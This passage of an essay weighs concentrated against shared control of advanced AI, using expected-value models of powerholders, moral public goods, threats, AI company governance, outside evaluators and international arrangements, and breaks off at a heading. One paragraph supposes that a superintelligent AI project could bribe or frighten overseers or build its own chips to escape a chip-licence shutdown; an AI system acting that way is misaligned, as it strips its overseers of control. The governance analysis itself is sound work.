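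When *p* and *q* are both 1 in 10,000, the expected value is about 0.0009 for a council of nine, about 0.01 with 100 powerholders, and about 0.43 with 10,000. Beyond about 30,000 powerholders it stays at 0.5, because each new member is as likely to be a rival as a bodhisattva. Adding more people then makes the result more predictable but no better on average.

Nobody knows the value of *p*. Forethought guesses that between 0.1% and 50% of people are committed enough to doing good with most of their resources, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those would start from the right moral intuitions. Multiplying the low guesses gives 1 person in a million, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 4.

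With this much uncertainty, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders raises the expected value by roughly the same amount. For example, suppose *p* and *q* have the same value, which is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on down to 1 in a million. The expected value is then about 0.09 with ten powerholders, 0.17 with a hundred, 0.26 with a thousand, 0.34 with 10,000, 0.42 with 100,000 and 0.49 with a million. Increasing the number beyond a million adds almost nothing.

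### Paying together for what everyone values a little

If most people turned out to be rivals, a few bodhisattvas would get very little. But the rivals might still gain by jointly funding something they all valued slightly. A *moral public good* is something many people want for moral reasons, though each would rather spend on private aims than pay for it alone. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962, using the example of poverty. Someone distressed by poverty is just as glad when another person pays to relieve it, so everyone might be willing to give only if everyone else did.

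Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person would most like to fill his galaxy with simulated copies of himself. He also values galaxies filled with new civilisations of happy people, whoever owns them, but only a thousandth as much. If they act separately, they all make copies. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies that he values a thousandth as much, so by his own standards he is a thousand times better off.

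In general, let *m* be how much a person values a dollar spent on the shared good compared with a dollar spent on his private project. If *N* people each move one dollar to the shared good, each gives up 1 and gains *N* × *m*, so everyone at least breaks even once *N* reaches 1/*m*. In the galaxy example, *m* is 1/1,000, so this takes a thousand people.

The number required could be far higher. In another example, the world has $100 trillion to spend. People value their private projects five billion times as much as the shared good, and they also want basic goods for themselves, such as food and shelter.

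| | Basic goods | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

Sharing out the money achieves nothing by itself, as the middle row shows, because each person would like everyone else to pay for the shared good while he carries on with his private project. Davidson and his co-authors had hoped that superintelligent AI could solve this with voluntary contracts, but they found the problem surprisingly hard to escape. Someone might edit his own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that he had no reason to join a contract. They think the most promising arrangement is to spread power widely and have a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

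How many people need to share power depends on *m*. Forethought guesses that *m* is between 1 in a million and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely, so adding powerholders keeps helping until there are about a million.

The largest group might not get its way. Suppose a tenth of the world's 10 billion people belong to one nation and value a dollar spent on national glory a hundred times as much as a dollar spent on the good shared by all humanity. They would gain ten times more by making a deal with each other than by joining everyone else. Better coordination would also help people who share terrible aims, such as wanting evildoers to suffer forever, and the survey on that question suggests there are many people who want this.

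A single ruler might fund shared goods if he treated his own choices as evidence of what similar beings elsewhere choose, even though he can't affect them. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* starts from the idea that the universe, or a multiverse, may contain huge numbers of beings who make decisions much as we do. If the ruler spends on something they would all value, he has evidence that they are doing so too. By his own standards he then gets an enormous return on each dollar, and the number of people sharing power on Earth hardly matters. But few people make decisions this way today, and a plan that relied on it would need a ruler with particular views about both physics and rationality.

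### Arguing with equals

Powerholders might also change each other's values, which this section has so far treated as formed separately. If they can't dismiss one another, they may hear criticism that flatterers would keep from a single ruler. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred. The benefit also depends on the powerholders spending time together, and would be lost if each retreated to a private estate with flattering AI advisers.

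A larger group sharing power might help because it is more likely to include people with rare moral ideas. The blog post *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a draft paper in which the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most will be mistaken, but a few may turn out to be real advances, as the case against slavery did. A powerholder with such a view could have AI develop the best version of it and then try to persuade the other powerholders. People without power could try too, but they might lack access to the best AI or be afraid to annoy those they depended on.

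One very curious powerholder could make these champions unnecessary by asking AI to build the strongest case for every moral view anyone has ever held, and to invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, so a group of about 10,000 would probably include at least one such person.

### One destroyer among many

Each new powerholder might also be what Forethought calls a *destroyer*, someone who would ruin everything. One might want to expand through space as fast as possible, setting off a race that wasted most of the resources there. Another might carry out a threat to trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached.

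The table adds destroyers to the earlier model, with *p* and *q* still at 1 in 10,000. A single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | 1 person in a million is a destroyer | 1 in 10,000 is a destroyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 | effectively 0 |
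| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | effectively 0 |

In a small group, a newcomer can do little harm on average, because the group probably doesn't have a bodhisattva yet and the future is worth little. A newcomer to a large group can do more harm, because the future is already worth a lot. Forethought's "wild guess" is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, which puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000.

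That result assumes a destroyer can act alone. Forethought thinks this is rather unlikely, since the other powerholders could foresee the danger and refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a commitment they could check. As with engineered pathogens, the risk depends on how many people can act without permission. If a million people decide by vote, a single destroyer among them would be outvoted.

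### How much to trust the estimate

Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1 million, though it thinks the true figure is probably higher. Its models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the tendency of coups to put the wrong people in charge. In these models, adding powerholders does little harm unless destroyers can act alone, so there is no strong reason to prefer a million powerholders to an electorate of billions. The models suggest that a coup by a dozen people would be much worse than an economy in which a million rich people owned nearly everything.

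The result depends heavily on the guessed rates, and Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is much less favourable than the example with equal numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals. They suggest that if 1 person in 10,000 had altruistic preferences, such people might make up only about 1 in 1,000 of those whose wants keep growing with their resources. That implies that about one person in ten has such wants, and nearly all of them would be rivals. The expected value would then level off at about 0.001, and ten or twenty powerholders would be enough to get most of that. The case for having many thousands of powerholders would have to rest mainly on moral public goods and better reflection.

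The estimate also assumes that powerholders differ as much as two people picked at random from the world's population. People who seize power together would probably be much more alike. If 10,000 party officials belonged to twenty factions and everyone in a faction had the same values, they would count as only twenty powerholders, and the expected value would fall from 0.43 to 0.002.

Selection could also work in a small group's favor. If 1 in 100 people at some AI company were bodhisattvas and 1 in 100 were rivals, 100 of its staff would do as well in the model as 10,000 people chosen at random. But any company, party or church would probably claim that its own members are better than average, and nobody has a reliable way to check.

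The effect of sharing power also depends on the shape of people's preferences. Suppose everyone wants up to $1 trillion for private projects and would give anything above that to a shared good, which they value a thousandth as much. A ruler with $100 trillion would give away $99 trillion, while a hundred people with $1 trillion each would give nothing. Even a binding agreement to contribute wouldn't be worth making, because each dollar a person gave would bring only $100 of shared spending, which they would value as much as 10 cents of private spending. Davidson and colleagues accept that a dictator can fund more shared goods in cases like this, though with several other plausible kinds of diminishing returns, many people acting together fund more.

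People might also spend a fixed share of their money on others, however much they have and however much good it does. The number of powerholders would then not affect total giving. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is a problem both for the view that great wealth would make a single ruler generous and for the theory that many people would move nearly all their spending to moral public goods once they could coordinate.

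If each additional resource adds less moral value than the last, that probably favours sharing power. If the first tenth of the universe's resources could achieve most of what matters, it would be very important for at least one person devoted to everyone's good to have a modest share, and much less important how large that share was.

### Threats and bans

When many people hold power, they can threaten each other, a danger that a single ruler would avoid. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to torture millions of them unless Bob hands over his galaxies. If he refuses, she may do it to show that her threats are serious. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. Either way, Bob would probably prefer a world without Alice. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could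 lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

Even a few threats could do a lot of damage if they are carried out and suffering is worse than happiness is good, or takes fewer resources to produce. Suppose resources used to carry out threats do ten times as much harm as they would otherwise do good. If 5% of all resources were used this way, the total value of the future would fall from 1 to 0.45. At 10%, it would be slightly below zero, which is worse than an empty universe. Reliable contracts, which make moral trade easier, could also make threats more believable. Moorhouse and MacAskill think preventing threats is worth large sacrifices, but they are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented them, or that it would last.

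The risk of extortion is probably the best argument for having few powerholders, or only one. But small groups face this risk too, since two hostile dictators are enough for extortion. And a single ruler who wanted to cause suffering wouldn't need to threaten anyone to do it.

Giving more people a vote wouldn't help if the majority banned what a minority valued most. In the auction, one bodhisattva in 10,000 people can end up with half of the distant galaxies. If the same 10,000 people voted on what to do with those galaxies instead, and most had a mild preference for leaving space untouched, the bodhisattva would get nothing. But moral public goods require some power to make people pay, and a government strong enough to collect the tax might also be strong enough to impose the ban. The benefits of sharing power therefore depend heavily on what the majority is allowed to decide.

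### Would one decent ruler be enough?

Some supporters of concentrating power think these models address the wrong concern, because a ruler with slight goodwill could make everyone now alive well off while giving up very little. They accept that one person's rule might end moral progress, but they think that even in its likely worst case everyone would have a good life, while the free spread of dangerous technology could at worst cause mass death.

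The low cost of giving everyone a good life is a better argument for having several powerholders than for having one. If it takes 4% of output, anyone who controls 5% can provide it, as long as the others don't interfere. Suppose one person in ten would be too selfish or indifferent to do so. A single ruler would then fail to provide it 10% of the time, while three equal powerholders whose characters are unrelated would all fail only 0.1% of the time.

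The same reasoning applies to beings that most people overlook. If some AI systems can suffer and preventing it costs little, a minority who cared about them could pay the rest to treat them well. Under a single ruler who didn't believe that AI could suffer, nobody could make that offer.

The supporters' argument also depends on how much better the best future would be than a comfortable one. On many common-sense views, a galaxy full of free, healthy and prosperous people would have most of the value that any future could have, and a decent ruler might well bring that about. But a total utilitarian would think that the ruler had lost almost all the possible value by leaving every other galaxy empty.

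## Ways to plan for the long run without a monopoly

The case for concentration depends on a last premise, that no arrangement that shares power more widely would give most of the same protection. A monopolist could end a race, keep engineered pathogens away from careless people and stick to a plan through several elections. Other arrangements might do much of this while leaving somebody able to overrule the people in charge, and a few already exist in rough form.

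### Who controls the most advanced AI

At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest AI models available to the public. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. The best *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind. A few companies therefore control the most advanced systems, but they keep each advance to themselves only until others catch up.

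OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia mostly police themselves. In September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord mentions future laws only vaguely.

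The US government does more in private. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models. These interventions are a check on the companies, but voters and courts can't easily check officials whose decisions they never hear about.

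### The cryptography findings of December 2026

While testing their own unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses.

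The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. VandeHei reports that these private talks began in the summer. The statement didn't name the affected algorithms, and the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They planned to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, and to add safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

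Outsiders still don't know whether the research itself stopped. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause the research and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company agreed. The NSA has since disputed such reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

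In some ways this small circle planned well. It acted before the danger had hurt anyone, and it gave banks, hospitals and governments time to replace their encryption before attackers knew what to look for. Although the NSA might have preferred to keep the weaknesses quiet and use them for spying, VandeHei says it warned the public sooner than even the companies expected.

Outsiders were much less able to correct mistakes. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and any cryptographer could examine it. Publishing was fairly safe because no system in use was at risk. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced another theoretical attack five days before the joint statement, this time on encryption standards built for the quantum era, and that independent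 cryptographers said it wasn't practical. Nobody outside the circle could make the same judgement about the secret findings. Caputo and colleagues report that mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the threat, while cryptocurrencies plunged.

The companies and the government could object to each other's plans, but a hospital in Brazil that relied on the same encryption had no say and had to decide how much to spend without being able to check the warning. The circle could have promised to publish its methods once most important systems had moved to the newer standards. That would have kept most of the protection and let outsiders judge later whether the secrecy had been justified.

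Having two companies probably helped too. Each had reason to think that others could find the same weaknesses, so keeping them secret for private advantage would have been risky. A sole developer could have read other people's messages for years with much less fear of discovery. The ability of others to find the same weaknesses also worries people who want to limit such research, because a pause at two American companies would not stop a third group elsewhere. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

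### What trustees and evaluators can stop

Anthropic divides control of the company between two small groups, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, the share is voted the same way as the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

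The trust could respond to a reckless chief executive by electing directors who would dismiss him. It can't cancel a training run or forbid a release, because the filing gives it no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It can also lose its majority by leaving seats unfilled. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board in early October 2026, and the chief executive, one of the other three directors, broke ties. He would therefore have decided any vote in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three.

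The trust can be overruled, but the terms are hard to check because the trust agreement wasn't public, according to loops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an earlier account by the trust's designers, describes a safeguard for shareholders that requires a larger supermajority as time passes and the technology grows more powerful.

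The law professor Jesse Fried thinks guardians nobody can remove tend to defeat their own purpose. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Fried's main example in AI is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and the safety-focused directors lost their seats. Fried argues that trustees who know others can remove them will avoid such fights and achieve more. He may be right, but trustees who avoid fights are least likely to act when safety would hurt the company most.

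OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has stronger formal powers. It appoints every member of the company's board, and its safety committee can veto decisions about safety. But nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the committee would often be vetoing decisions made by its own members or their colleagues.

Outside evaluators have less power but more independence. They can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not mention, and tell the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that in October 2026 the company began giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

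Outside assessors can't always show their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

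Evaluators can't stop a company from using a model they consider dangerous. By contrast, an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. A law could give an AI regulator similar power and let it rely on evaluators' reports. Even a perfectly governed company can restrain only itself. If Anthropic's trustees forced a six-month delay, for example, OpenAI and Google could carry on.

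### One national project or several

The remaining designs try to restrain everyone at once. They protect different parts of planning capacity, as the table shows.

| Design | Helps most with | Gives up most on |
|---|---|---|
| One national project | Freedom from domestic rivals | Knowledge, correction and breadth of aims |
| Several national projects | Knowledge and correction | Freedom from danger by rivals |
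| A joint international project | Freedom from danger by rivals, breadth of aims | Freedom from obstruction by members |
| An agreement between rival powers | Freedom from danger by rivals, durability | Aims, if one power is an autocracy |
| Central limits on dangerous uses | Knowledge and correction | Some protection from misuse |
| Mandates that expire | Correction | Horizon and durability |

Suppose the leading American companies are one month apart and their nearest Chinese competitor is nine months behind. If the leader stops for two months of safety tests, it loses first place to an American rival. If the companies merged, the combined project could stop for almost nine months and stay ahead.

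Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), doubt that merging Western AGI projects would work well. China might see the merger as a bid for dominance and race harder. A single project might be easier to guard, but spies would also try harder to get in. Above all, merging would concentrate power, and they tentatively conclude that this makes it a bad idea. Separate companies have to win customers, so they have more reason than a sole project to share their systems, which lets the public use good AI and learn what it can do.

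A government could also get the main benefit without a merger by requiring every company in the country to pass the same tests before training a larger model, so that none would lose its place by waiting. The companies would still compete, employ different experts and check one another's claims, and courts and a legislature could overrule the regulator. Domestic racing is therefore a poor reason for a monopoly in any country whose government can enforce such a rule. But a government can't enforce the rule abroad, so the nine months would still be the limit.

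### Building it together, or dividing the future

Countries could remove that limit by building the technology jointly. The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither side would go first, but countries have shared control of less dangerous technology. In 1964 the United States and other countries founded Intelsat to run a global system of communications satellites. The American company Comsat began with about 61% of the votes, which reflected America's lead. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's votes at 40%.

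Intelsat suggests how a leading country could share a technology gradually. Other countries accepted unequal terms at first because they expected better ones later, which they got. But control of a satellite network didn't give the leading country the power to overthrow the other members' governments. If the leading country in a joint AI project kept the only working copy of a superintelligence, it might have no reason to accept more equal terms later. The other members would need their own inspectors inside the project from the beginning, and some way to stop it.

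Rivals might instead keep separate projects and agree on how fast to go. AI safety writers often call a future in which the United States, China and others slow down under mutual inspection "Plan A". The race models suggested that this can work if each side quickly sees when the other stops. It also leaves two systems of government, so a failure in one can serve as a warning to the other.

If a deal lets each power do as it likes with its share of space, an autocrat could gain permanent control over vastly more people than have ever lived. Even if their lives were worth living, they might never be able to replace him. Letting each owner decide how to use its resources keeps options open for the owners, but may not do so for the people they rule.

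How bad it is to split the future equally with an autocracy depends on what would happen without the deal. If the autocracy has a 50% chance of winning everything in an open contest, it gets half of the future on average either way. If its chance is only 20%, an equal split raises its expected share from 20% to 50%. The split would then leave less of the future free on average than the contest would, unless the contest had more than a 37.5% chance of destroying both sides.

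Such a deal could also make autocrats safer at home. After the Napoleonic Wars, the great powers of Europe avoided fighting one another for almost forty years. During that time, Austria, Prussia and Russia cooperated to suppress liberal revolts, and in 1821 Austrian troops overthrew a constitutional government in Naples. A better agreement would forbid the powers from helping to keep each other's rulers in office and let people move from one power's territory to another's. An autocrat might refuse those terms, and they would be hard to enforce later.

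### Limits on dangerous uses and powers that run out

Most uses of AI don't endanger anyone except perhaps the user, so it is possible to limit the dangerous few and leave the rest open. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first restrict its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Millions of people could then use the model to check a government's budget or look for flaws in its flood defences, which is the kind of outside criticism a small group would lack.

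The protection lasts only until someone publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities. A few months may be long enough to repair important software, but not to prepare the world for a new pathogen. Limits on the worst capabilities would therefore have to cover open-weight developers in every country, which requires an international agreement. A legislature could write the list of restricted uses, and a court could hear appeals from people the regulator had wrongly refused, such as vaccine researchers.

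If an emergency calls for concentrated power, a time limit might make it safer. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months to deal with a particular crisis, and for about three centuries they gave the power back. Then Sulla took the office without a fixed term in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies more loyal to them than to the republic. Robot soldiers that obeyed only their commander would create the same problem.

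An expiry date also does little if lawmakers renew the power automatically. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress let investigators demand many kinds of business records under a provision due to expire in 2005, then kept renewing it until 2020. But the need for another vote did some good in 2015. Edward Snowden had revealed that the NSA was using the provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that practice as part of the renewal.

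AI might allow a stronger kind of time limit. Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless someone renews a digital licence. Suppose nine countries share an AI project whose chips need a new licence every year, and at least five countries must approve it. Each country decides independently. If the project abuses its power and each country has an 80% chance of noticing and refusing, the chips stop working 98% of the time. If the project is behaving well and each country has a 30% chance of wrongly refusing, they stop only 10% of the time. A single country with the same judgement would miss 20% of abuses and wrongly shut down a good project 30% of the time.

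These figures depend on the countries judging independently and on nobody getting round the licence. A project with superintelligent AI might bribe or frighten members, or build its own chips, so the licence would have to apply before the project became that powerful.

Time limits on power make it harder to plan sixty years ahead, because people with a five-year mandate may not start projects that their successors could cancel. A partial solution is to let the mandate expire but protect the projects funded under it. Canada's pension fund, for instance, keeps investing for future retirees whichever party is in office.

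### Giving future people a representative

All of these arrangements could work perfectly and still neglect the distant future, since none of them requires the people in charge to care about it. Some countries have tried to give future generations official representation. The best-known example is in Wales, where a 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them and reviews their work. The commissioner can't block a decision, but public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations or explain why they won't.

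The commissioner's clearest apparent success came in 2019. Sophie Howe, who then held the post, had argued against a new motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. A planning inspector supported the road, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost and the environmental damage. Howe may have influenced him, but he might have rejected the road because of its cost alone.

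Elsewhere the law has been weak. A High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure and described it as deliberately vague and aspirational. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales reported that the law had influenced public bodies but hadn't driven the system-wide change it was meant to. The law has probably made officials think about the future more often and perhaps changed a few large decisions.

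Public bodies set up to consider the long term have lasted less time when they had more power. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, with the power to comment on bills and ask for time to examine them, but let it lapse in 2006. Hungary appointed an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008, and by 2012 had reduced the post to a deputy within another office. Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future, which mostly advises, has existed since 1993. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that politicians more readily tolerate bodies they can ignore.

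*The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021) lists four reforms that Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed to lengthen governments' horizons: government research institutions and archivists, posterity impact assessments, futures assemblies, and legislative houses for future generations. An impact assessment would require a minister who wanted to cancel a sea wall to publish an estimate of the damage eighty years later. A futures assembly would consist of ordinary citizens with a mandate to represent future people, and its members would not have to win elections. Both reforms would help governments plan further ahead and with better knowledge, without giving anyone unchecked power.

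Some experimental evidence suggests that a mandate to represent future people changes decisions. Kamijo and colleagues (2017) had small groups in Japan choose between taking more money themselves and leaving more for the groups that came after them. Of the ordinary groups, 28% chose to leave more, compared with 60% of groups in which one member had the job of speaking for later groups. The stakes were small and nobody had to face angry voters afterwards, but the difference is large for such a simple change.

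A legislative house for future generations would have more power than a Welsh commissioner, and more scope to misuse it. Future people can't correct its members or vote them out. If the house could veto any law, its members might block every policy they disliked and claim that trillions of unborn people agreed with them. They would do less damage with a power like that of Britain's House of Lords, which can delay most bills for about a year. A government determined to cancel the sea wall could still do so, but only after defending the decision in public for another year.

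## Weighing the gains against the risks

A monopoly might still prevent some disasters that treaties, regulators and expiring mandates would not. A longtermist has to decide whether this extra protection is worth a higher risk of a lasting bad future. To do so with numbers, they must list possible futures, assign each a probability, and judge how good or bad each would be.

### Five possible futures

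- *Extinction.* Everyone dies, and nobody lives afterwards.
- *Vast suffering.* Enormous numbers of people, animals or AI systems live in misery, because someone in power wants this or doesn't care.
- *Permanent tyranny.* Humanity survives, but most people have no freedom and no realistic way to get it back.
- *A comfortable future far below the best possible.* People are safe and rich but miss most of what the future could have achieved.
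- *A near-best future.* People work out what matters most and devote most of their resources to it.

These categories overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the permanent loss of human influence over the future as an existential catastrophe even if people remain prosperous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a stable global totalitarian regime could destroy most of the future's expected value even if there were still a very small chance of a successful revolution.

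### A break-even calculation

Suppose extinction is worth 0, and a future in which humanity survives the wide spread of a dangerous technology is worth 1 on average. If wide spread carries a 20% risk of extinction, its expected value is 0.8. If concentrating control in a small group cuts the risk to 10%, its expected value is 0.9 times the average value of the futures in which humanity survives under that control. Concentration has the higher expected value only if those futures are worth more than about 89% as much as the ones in which humanity survives wide spread. These figures are illustrative.

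Now suppose that 5 of the 90 percentage points are futures worth −1, as bad as a good future is good. To break even with the alternative, the other 85 points need an average value of (0.8 + 0.05)/0.85 = 1.0. Concentration then has to produce futures just as good as the alternative in every other case, because the bad futures cancel out the gain from preventing extinction.

The table shows how valuable the surviving futures under concentration would need to be at other levels of risk. The figures in the last column apply to the futures that aren't terrible.

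| Extinction risk under wide spread | Extinction risk under concentration | Value needed | Value needed with 5 points of terrible futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 96% | 106% |
| 20% | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| 50% | 10% | 56% | 65% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Someone who expects the wide spread of transformative technologies to kill nearly everyone can accept a fairly bad ruler, while someone who puts that risk at 5% should accept almost no loss of value from concentrating control. People who agree about the dangers of tyranny may therefore disagree about concentration because they disagree about the dangers of proliferation.

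Spreading the technologies widely could also lead to terrible futures, for example if rivals carry out threats. If 2% of the futures under wide spread were terrible, the value required of concentration in the example's 20% row would fall from 100% to 95%. But trying to gain control is dangerous too. If the attempt had a 5% chance of starting a war that killed everyone, the required value would rise from 89% to 94%, even without any terrible futures.

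The best alternative to concentration may also be better than spreading control widely. An international agreement that cut the extinction risk to 12% and kept 97% of the future's value would be worth 0.85 (0.88 × 0.97). Concentration would then need to keep 95% of the future's value to match it.

One supporter of concentration puts the chance of a very bad outcome under a single ruler at 1% to 10%. If such an outcome is worth −1, the other futures must be worth 91% at the low end of that range and 113% at the high end. Even a reader who accepts this estimate could therefore reach either conclusion.

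### Is survival all that matters?

Bostrom has proposed a simpler rule, *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against it by splitting an action's effect into two parts. One is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by how good the future would have been without the action. The other is the change in how good the future is, multiplied by the new chance of avoiding catastrophe.

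Suppose concentration raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 90% but lowers the value of the resulting future from 1 to 0.85. The gain is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and the loss is 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, so concentration makes things worse overall. Someone following maxipok would still choose it, because that rule counts only the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Ignoring the loss would be reasonable if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, but Forethought doubts this. A permanent dictator could create a society of almost any value, depending on what he wanted. Different groups might also divide up space, with some using their share well and others badly. If futures can fall between the two extremes, a small group could avoid every existential catastrophe and still make the future much worse than it would otherwise have been.

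### How moral views change the answer

People can agree on every probability and still disagree about concentration. The table uses invented probabilities and three sets of values.

| Future | Chance under wide spread | Chance under concentration | Value if extra resources soon add little | Value to a total utilitarian | First view, with suffering ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
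| Vast suffering | 1% | 2% | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Permanent tyranny | 9% | 13% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Comfortable | 40% | 65% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Near-best | 30% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Expected value under wide spread** | | | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| **Expected value under concentration** | | | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Concentrating control is slightly better than not doing so if extra resources soon add little value. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with little suffering among animals or AI systems. Few people would give that up for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

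Given the same probabilities, a total utilitarian would strongly prefer that control be spread widely. Control by a small group would lower the chance of extinction, but this hardly helps if most of the extra futures in which humanity survives are comfortable ones that leave most galaxies empty.

If suffering counts ten times as much, the extra percentage point of risk of vast suffering lowers the expected value of concentration by 0.1, which is enough to make spreading control widely the better option. But someone who thought threats between rivals were the most likely cause of vast suffering would assign different probabilities, and might therefore prefer concentration.

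If there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad it can be, a common-sense utopia might have nearly all the value that any future could have, while a cruel power could fill about ten billion trillion star systems with suffering. Forethought points out that even a minuscule chance of this would make humanity's survival bad on average. The strange result is that if concentrating control reduced the risk of extinction, that would be a reason against concentration.

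Schmidt and Barrett note that on some views, extinction is bad for the people who die in it, but the absence of later generations is neutral. Even on these views, if concentration cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, it would save 800 million of today's 8 billion people in expectation, which is a strong argument for it. But many people who see no need to create happy lives think it is wrong to create miserable ones. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a future with a trillion miserable people means 10 billion more miserable lives in expectation.

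Someone unsure which view is right could weight each one by how likely it seems. If the best future is worth 1 on both of the first two views in the table, concentration gains about 0.02 on the first view and loses about 0.21 on the second. She would have to be more than 90% sure of the first view to favour concentration. However, philosophers have no agreed way to compare values between moral theories, and Forethought warns that some methods let the theory with the most extreme stakes dominate the decision.

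### When nobody knows the probabilities

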